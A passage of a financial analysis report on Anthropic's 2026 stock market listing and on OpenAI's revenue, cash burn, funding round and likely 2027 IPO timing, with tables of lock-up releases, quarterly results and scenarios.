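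More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion track the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Min Moon, an analyst at JPMorgan, expects them to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares, about twice Inquisitr's figure of roughly $6 billion. Even the higher estimate amounts to only about 100 million shares at the 3 December price, or 12% of the number investors traded on the first day.

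This buying also doesn't depend on listing first. If OpenAI lists on the Nasdaq in 2027 and is large enough, the funds will have to buy its shares under the same rule, as Parekh (2026) expects in *AI*. They would pay for those shares by selling a little of everything else in the index, including Anthropic.

The lock-up will release far more shares than the index funds need to buy. Directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. The table lists the later releases that MarketWatch found in the prospectus, valued at the 3 December closing price.

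| Release date | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $37 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $37 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $43 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $43 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $206 billion |

Holders can sell more of their shares after each quarter's results over the next year, until they are free to sell all of them. Many will not want to sell. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, and both have business reasons to keep their shares. But on 15 December alone, holders will become free to sell three times as much stock as JPMorgan expects the index funds to buy six days later.

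The largest release in the table, of 1.7 billion Anthropic shares, could coincide with OpenAI's listing. Anthropic has until the end of March to file its first annual report, so the shares should become saleable in February, March or early April. If OpenAI wants to list in the spring with audited accounts for 2026, it may be asking investors for $60 billion or more just as early backers of Anthropic, its closest rival, offer them shares. Investors could then run short of money, which did not happen in November. Listing in the autumn would let OpenAI avoid the largest release, though not the later ones.

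The early sales also weaken investors' right to sue under section 11. So many other shares are on sale from the first morning that anyone who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove their shares came from the offering.

### Listed shares as pay

Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). An engineer with 10,000 shares could have sold 1,000 of them for about $97,000 at the closing price. OpenAI's staff have to wait for the company to arrange a tender offer before they can sell.

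The engineer's other 9,000 shares were worth about $665,000 at the following week's low and $1.09 million on 3 December. OpenAI's staff saw no such swings on paper, because the last price set for their shares dates from March. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, had fallen sharply in the six months after its IPO, and that employees who held on to theirs lost out.

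There is little evidence yet that the listing has helped Anthropic hire. Fortune reported on 1 December that Amodei asks new recruits to tell rival companies why they turned them down. Some recruits must therefore have chosen Anthropic over rivals, but Fortune's headline linked the request to their reasons, not to the shares, and gave no numbers. A count of researchers moving in each direction between Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after November, would be much more useful. Data from the first months could also mislead, because some people stay only until they can sell, and most of Anthropic's staff still hold locked-up shares.

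Listed shares are also useful for buying other companies, because the owners can look up the value of the shares they are offered and sell them later. Large acquisitions take months to negotiate, so it is too soon to see any effect. Owners may ask for protection against price swings, since the shares rose by two-thirds from their low to their high in less than two weeks.

### Whose numbers become the standard

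Rolfes predicted in April that the first AI developer to list would set the standard for valuing the others. On its IPO website, Anthropic highlighted a more than twelvefold rise in quarterly revenue over the year, a similar rise in the number of large customers, and a more than fourfold improvement in compute efficiency. These measures suit a company that sells mainly to businesses, but one with a billion users, most of whom pay nothing, would have chosen others.

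Commentators began comparing the two companies but disagreed about which was in the stronger position. Two days after Anthropic published its S-1, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, pointed to OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue. By 4 December, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thought OpenAI was caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower valuation than the previous one, which for OpenAI was $852 billion.

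Whether the trap is real depends heavily on the day's share price. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $68 billion, and the IPO price valued the company at 22 times that on a fully diluted basis. At the same multiple of its September run rate of almost $50 billion, OpenAI would be worth about $1.1 trillion, which is more than Altman was reportedly holding out for in June.

OpenAI would probably get a lower multiple than Anthropic because it loses much more money. It would need about 17 times revenue to match its March valuation, 23% less than Anthropic's multiple at the IPO. A discount of that size is plausible, but Pejic made the argument just after a rally had weakened it. At the 3 December price, Anthropic's multiple was 32, so OpenAI would avoid a down round with a multiple little more than half of Anthropic's.

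Professional analysts have only begun to publish their views. According to Dina, the investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share, and the average target among five analysts who recommended buying was about $116, which the price passed within two weeks. New Constructs was far more pessimistic, saying in October that the whole company might be worth only $144 billion. Banks that sell an IPO customarily wait 25 days before publishing research on it, so most of Wall Street's reports on Anthropic should appear from about 14 December. Those analysts are likely to apply the measures they choose for Anthropic to OpenAI later.

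### What OpenAI gains by going second

OpenAI can now study Anthropic's accounts, contracts and list of risks, while Anthropic knows OpenAI's only from leaks. OpenAI will soon be able to read the SEC's questions to Anthropic as well. SEC staff publish their comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so Anthropic's could appear from about 17 December. If the staff challenged Anthropic's decision to count the full price of partner sales, or its description of its compute commitments, OpenAI's lawyers can address the same points before the SEC raises them. That could save one or two rounds of comments, or about one to two months.

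OpenAI can also now use Anthropic's share price as a benchmark, which it couldn't do when Altman reportedly turned down a valuation below $1 trillion. In late November that price would have supported a cautious valuation of OpenAI, and a week later an ambitious one. By the time OpenAI lists, Anthropic will have reported at least one more quarter, and investors will have seen how its share price responds to the lock-up releases. A steadier price would be more useful to OpenAI, but it could just as well settle below $83.

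The other benefit of waiting is time to improve the company's results, but they can get worse instead, as Anthropic's did. If it had listed in September, as Friar expected, its newest accounts would have ended in June, with its first quarterly operating profit and revenue growth of 144%. By November those accounts had expired, and it had to show investors an operating loss and growth of 47%. It still sold its shares above the range, but the slowdown was one of the main things investors asked about on the first day of trading, and they would not have known about it in September.

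## OpenAI's finances and the 2027 date, October to December 2026

On 19 August Friar gave OpenAI's staff one condition for listing before 2027, that growth keep accelerating. She also told them that the money raised in March "gives us flexibility". Growth met her condition for about six more weeks, as OpenAI's run rate rose from about $40 billion in mid-August to roughly $50 billion at the end of September. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion.

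Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on 11 September, while business was still good, so he can't have done it because the finance chief's condition had not been met. His decision turned out to spare OpenAI some embarrassment. If the company had listed in November, as Anthropic did, its new shareholders would have learned within weeks that sales had stopped growing, and their lawyers would have asked when managers had found out.

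### The third quarter

OpenAI told investors on 10 November that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. That was almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and reported in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

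The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss including share-based pay was $13.5 billion. In the table, share-based pay for the second quarter is calculated by subtraction.

| 2026, $ billion | April to June | July to September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | +3.3 |
| Operating costs | 19.0 | 23.5 | +4.5 |
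| Operating loss | 12.3 | 13.5 | +1.2 |
| Share-based pay | 2.2 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 | +0.8 |

Each extra dollar of sales came with about $1.36 of extra costs, down from about $4 in the second quarter. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI's losses still grew as sales rose. To break even, it will have to add sales much faster than costs, which it has not yet done in any quarter of 2026.

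### No growth since September

On 3 December the Journal reported that the run rate had stalled nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target, implying a target of about $62 billion. If that was the goal for the end of November, the run rate had to grow about 11% a month from September. It had grown faster than that in July and again between mid-August and the end of September, so the target was not unrealistic.

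The Journal's sources blamed the stall mainly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that consumers and businesses both spent less in October and November than OpenAI had expected. Google's new model, Neon, has also been taking customers, but it came out in late November, too late to explain much of the stall.

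The run rate is slightly imprecise. OpenAI adds up what it earns from active subscriptions and projects a year of other use from recent data, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini. Both figures are also rounded, so outsiders could miss a rise or fall in sales of a few per cent.

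OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". The first claim is believable, because business sales made up a little over 40% of June's run rate of about $30 billion, or roughly $12.5 billion, and doubling that gives $25 billion, half of September's total. Brockman also said in November that businesses now bring in more than half. But the third quarter ended before the stall began, so the reply does not contradict the Journal's story.

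Advertising is still too small to close the $12 billion gap between OpenAI's actual run rate and its target. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion in August. Even if that has tripled since then, it covers only a quarter of the gap.

OpenAI nevertheless told investors recently to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026, about 16% more than it had previously forecast, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). That includes almost $13 billion for the fourth quarter. An annual run rate of $50 billion brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI can nearly meet the fourth-quarter forecast without growing.

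The forecast for 2027 is far more demanding. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. To reach that from a run rate of $50 billion a year, sales would have to grow by about 11% every month, and the run rate would end 2027 at around $175 billion. OpenAI has grown that fast for several months at a time, but not throughout 2026.

### How long the March money lasts

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. In February, OpenAI had forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, according to the same article, and it burned $8 billion in 2025.

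The first quarter of 2026 accounted for $3.7 billion of the burn, although the operating loss was $9.3 billion. That leaves about $41 billion for the other nine months. If the fourth quarter is like the third, adjusted losses for those months should be around $32 billion, so about $9 billion must have gone on spending not yet counted in operating costs. 杨 names computing contracts and hardware as the main uses of cash. OpenAI is developing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device.

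If OpenAI burned a steady $45 billion a year, the $122 billion from the March round would last about two years and eight months, until December 2028. That assumes the whole sum was available on 1 April and OpenAI had no other cash. A better estimate first subtracts the $41 billion for the rest of 2026, which leaves $81 billion at the start of 2027.

What happens next depends mostly on revenue. OpenAI's forecasts imply that it will spend about $145 billion in 2027 and take in $105 billion from customers. The last two rows of the table show the same spending with lower revenue.

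| From January 2027 | Burn per year | March money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027, then its longer-term projection | $40 billion, then $64 billion | August 2028 |
| Same pace as April to December 2026 | $55 billion | June 2028 |
| Revenue of $75 billion in 2027 | $70 billion | February 2028 |
| Revenue stuck at $50 billion | $95 billion | November 2027 |

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) mentions a July presentation in which OpenAI projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion now expected for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the other three years, or about $64 billion a year. The presentation is older than the new burn forecasts, so its figures for the later years may be out of date too.

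The bottom row is too pessimistic in one way. If a company's sales stopped growing, it would need less computing power to serve customers and would presumably cut some of its research. How much OpenAI could cut depends on its contracts, which Rolfes and Munster disagreed about in the spring. OpenAI estimated earlier in the year that its computing agreements would cost about $750 billion by 2030, according to 杨.

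All the rows leave out OpenAI's other cash. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion "on its balance sheet" in early December. This is compatible with 杨's figure of more than $100 billion at the end of September, since SoftBank paid its last $10 billion on 1 October and other investors put in $11 billion in the autumn. If the $130 billion is all cash, it would last until about April 2029 on OpenAI's own forecasts, or until about April 2028 if revenue stayed at $50 billion. OpenAI would have to raise money well before it ran out, because suppliers with long contracts get nervous when a customer's cash runs low.

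Friar was right about flexibility, at least in paying OpenAI's bills. The company could stay private through 2027 and still have cash, unless sales stay flat and it refuses to cut spending. The second quarter's figures had made the money raised in March look more likely to run out in 2027, but losses have since grown more slowly.

### The $20 billion round

In September OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that part of the purpose was to have more cash in case the 2027 listing slipped. Too few investors wanted to buy, and by the end of October the company had cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it had secured about $11 billion by early November.

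The remaining $9 billion has been hard to raise. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has given investors more time. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients was interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. In March, OpenAI had raised more than $3 billion from individuals through their banks.

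The missing $9 billion would cover little more than two months of cash burn, so OpenAI can do without it. The $1.25 trillion valuation is a bigger problem because investors pay 25 times OpenAI's run rate. Buyers in Anthropic's IPO paid 22 times for a company that was growing and close to breaking even. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the two companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

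The gap between the two companies' valuations was already wider than that. The newspaper valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, counting only shares already issued. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic was worth about $1.9 trillion at the end of November, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation about a third lower.

Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly. At $1 trillion, for example, the investors who bought in March would still make a profit, but the buyers of the newest $11 billion of stock would lose a fifth of their money. Late investors sometimes insist on a clause that gives them extra shares if the IPO price is below what they paid. Square's last private backers had one, and after the company went public with Friar as finance chief, it had to issue them about $93 million of additional stock. Nobody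 has reported whether OpenAI's new investors have the same protection.

In June, Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Private investors have now bought a small stake in the company at a valuation a quarter higher than that. If he still delays the IPO over price, it will be because he doubts that public investors would match the private valuation.

A listing would also make it easier for OpenAI to borrow. Dina notes that OpenAI plans to use debt markets to pay for its growth, but has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its debt expensive. Lenders could judge its finances much more easily if it published audited accounts every year.

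### What Brockman says about the date

On 4 November Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, that he believed OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027. Asked whether it could list that year, he said yes. Both answers are weaker than Friar's statement that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", because a company that is ready and able to list may still wait. But Brockman spoke publicly, while Friar's words came from people who had heard her at a staff meeting.

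The newest date is more precise but comes from unnamed sources. At the start of December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved its listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) called this a delay, which it is compared with the plans for 2026. But Friar had allowed for any time up to the end of December 2027, so the first half is early in her range.

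Brockman was more definite in a memo to staff on 3 December, the day of the Journal's story about stalled sales. "We're going to become a public company," he wrote, and told them outsiders would examine its business figures more closely. He said OpenAI's "north star" would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of weekly ChatGPT users.

Time-discounted revenue counts money expected later as worth less than money now, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) explains. Suppose a team can choose between a product that would bring in $100 million in six months and one that would bring in $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the slower product is worth more today, at about $124 million compared with $95 million. At 50% a year, the faster one is worth more, at about $82 million compared with $67 million. The higher the discount rate, the more the rule favors quick revenue,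 but the press accounts of the memo don't give the rate.

Brockman wrote that most projects should aim for a horizon of about six months because "two years is an eternity in AI", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs "a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, so about 11 in 12 users bring in no subscription revenue, though OpenAI shows advertisements to some of them.

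The memo also makes exceptions. OpenAI will keep the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT and continue making long-term bets such as using AI to develop drugs. It will also keep investing to have the best general reasoning models, which Brockman expects to be the main basis of its revenue over the next two years. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him telling staff to accept the pressures that go with "running a disciplined business" but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission".

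Even so, a team that wants to start something new now has to think first about what it will earn. In *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, the consultant Neely (2026) highlighted Brockman's warning that OpenAI will sometimes build for "companies who can pay for a new capability" before it can offer the capability to everyone. He saw this as a change in whom the company builds for. That seems right, though businesses already supplied over half of the revenue, so the memo partly describes a change that had already happened.

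Safety research is harder to fit into the new rule because most of it earns nothing within six months. Constantin's account of the protected bets includes drug development and reasoning models but not safety. OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues, but it doesn't govern which projects managers staff in January. In September, Altman wanted OpenAI to stay private for a while so it could make choices that were not obviously good for business. Twelve weeks later it was still private, but was asking staff to consider revenue before anything else. Brockman's exception for the mission may prove generous, but that depends on managers using it while under pressure to meet sales targets.

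The goal also measures revenue rather than profit, a gap that matters to investors. By this measure, a product that brings in $100 million and costs $150 million to run beats one that brings in $90 million and costs $20 million. Brockman wrote that revenue is "driven by efficiency", since computing power saved in one place can be used to earn money in another. That holds while demand exceeds OpenAI's computing capacity, but in a quarter when customers spend less than expected, the spare computers earn nothing.

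### A calendar for 2027

OpenAI is very unlikely to list by 16 February, before it needs audited accounts for 2026. It would have to publish its S-1 in January, while raising a private round and just after missing a target.

The largest listed companies must publish their audited accounts within 60 days of the year's end, which in 2027 means by 1 March. OpenAI has never had to do this, and in the spring Friar reportedly thought its controls were not good enough, so producing audited accounts by mid-March would be quick. SEC staff have had a draft since June and have probably asked most of their questions about the business, but new annual accounts usually bring a few more. The table allows about two weeks for those. The later dates follow Anthropic's schedule of 15 days from the public filing to the roadshow and eight more days to the pricing, adjusted for weekends and public holidays.

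| Step | Everything on time | Audit three weeks late | After the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors sign the 2026 accounts | 15 March | 5 April | Already done |
| OpenAI publishes its S-1 | 1 April | 17 May | 23 August |
| Newest accounts in the S-1 | All of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Roadshow begins | 19 April | 1 June | 7 September |
| Shares start trading | 28 April | 10 June | 16 September |

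The earliest realistic month for the listing is therefore April. If the audit ran three weeks late, the listing would be delayed by about six weeks, because OpenAI would miss the 14 May deadline for using the 2026 accounts alone and would have to add its first-quarter results. Either listing date would be in the first half of the year, as the Financial Times reported.

OpenAI could save a few weeks by publishing its S-1 in early February with the September accounts and adding the audited accounts in March. The 15-day wait would end before the audit did, so the shares could start trading in late March. Anthropic did something similar when it added its third-quarter accounts a week after its first public filing. But OpenAI's competitors and customers would have an extra month to study its contracts and losses before it could start marketing the shares, and the SEC might not clear the new accounts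 that quickly.

Slow sales are the most likely cause of a longer delay. The 2026 accounts will make OpenAI's growth look stronger than it is, because fourth-quarter revenue will be about 25% higher than third-quarter revenue even if the run rate stays at $50 billion. But if the run rate is still flat in the first quarter of 2027, revenue will be the same as in the fourth quarter, $12.5 billion. If sales instead start growing by 11% a month in January, as the forecast for 2027 requires, revenue will be about $15.5 billion.

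OpenAI could not hide a bad first quarter by listing in April. The quarter ends on 31 March, and banks normally want a company that prices its shares a few weeks later to give investors at least a preliminary estimate. The S-1 must also describe known trends, and two months without growth would be hard to leave out. Brockman's memo would not help in time either, because a six-month project that began in December would bring in its first money in June. Investors would see that money in the accounts only if OpenAI listed after the summer.

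The timing of the other possible causes of delay is harder to predict. Investors may value OpenAI at less than $1.25 trillion, especially if Anthropic's largest release of locked-up shares, due by early April, lowers Anthropic's share price just before OpenAI's roadshow. The auditors may find problems that take months to fix. Altman's September condition about the public mood still applies.
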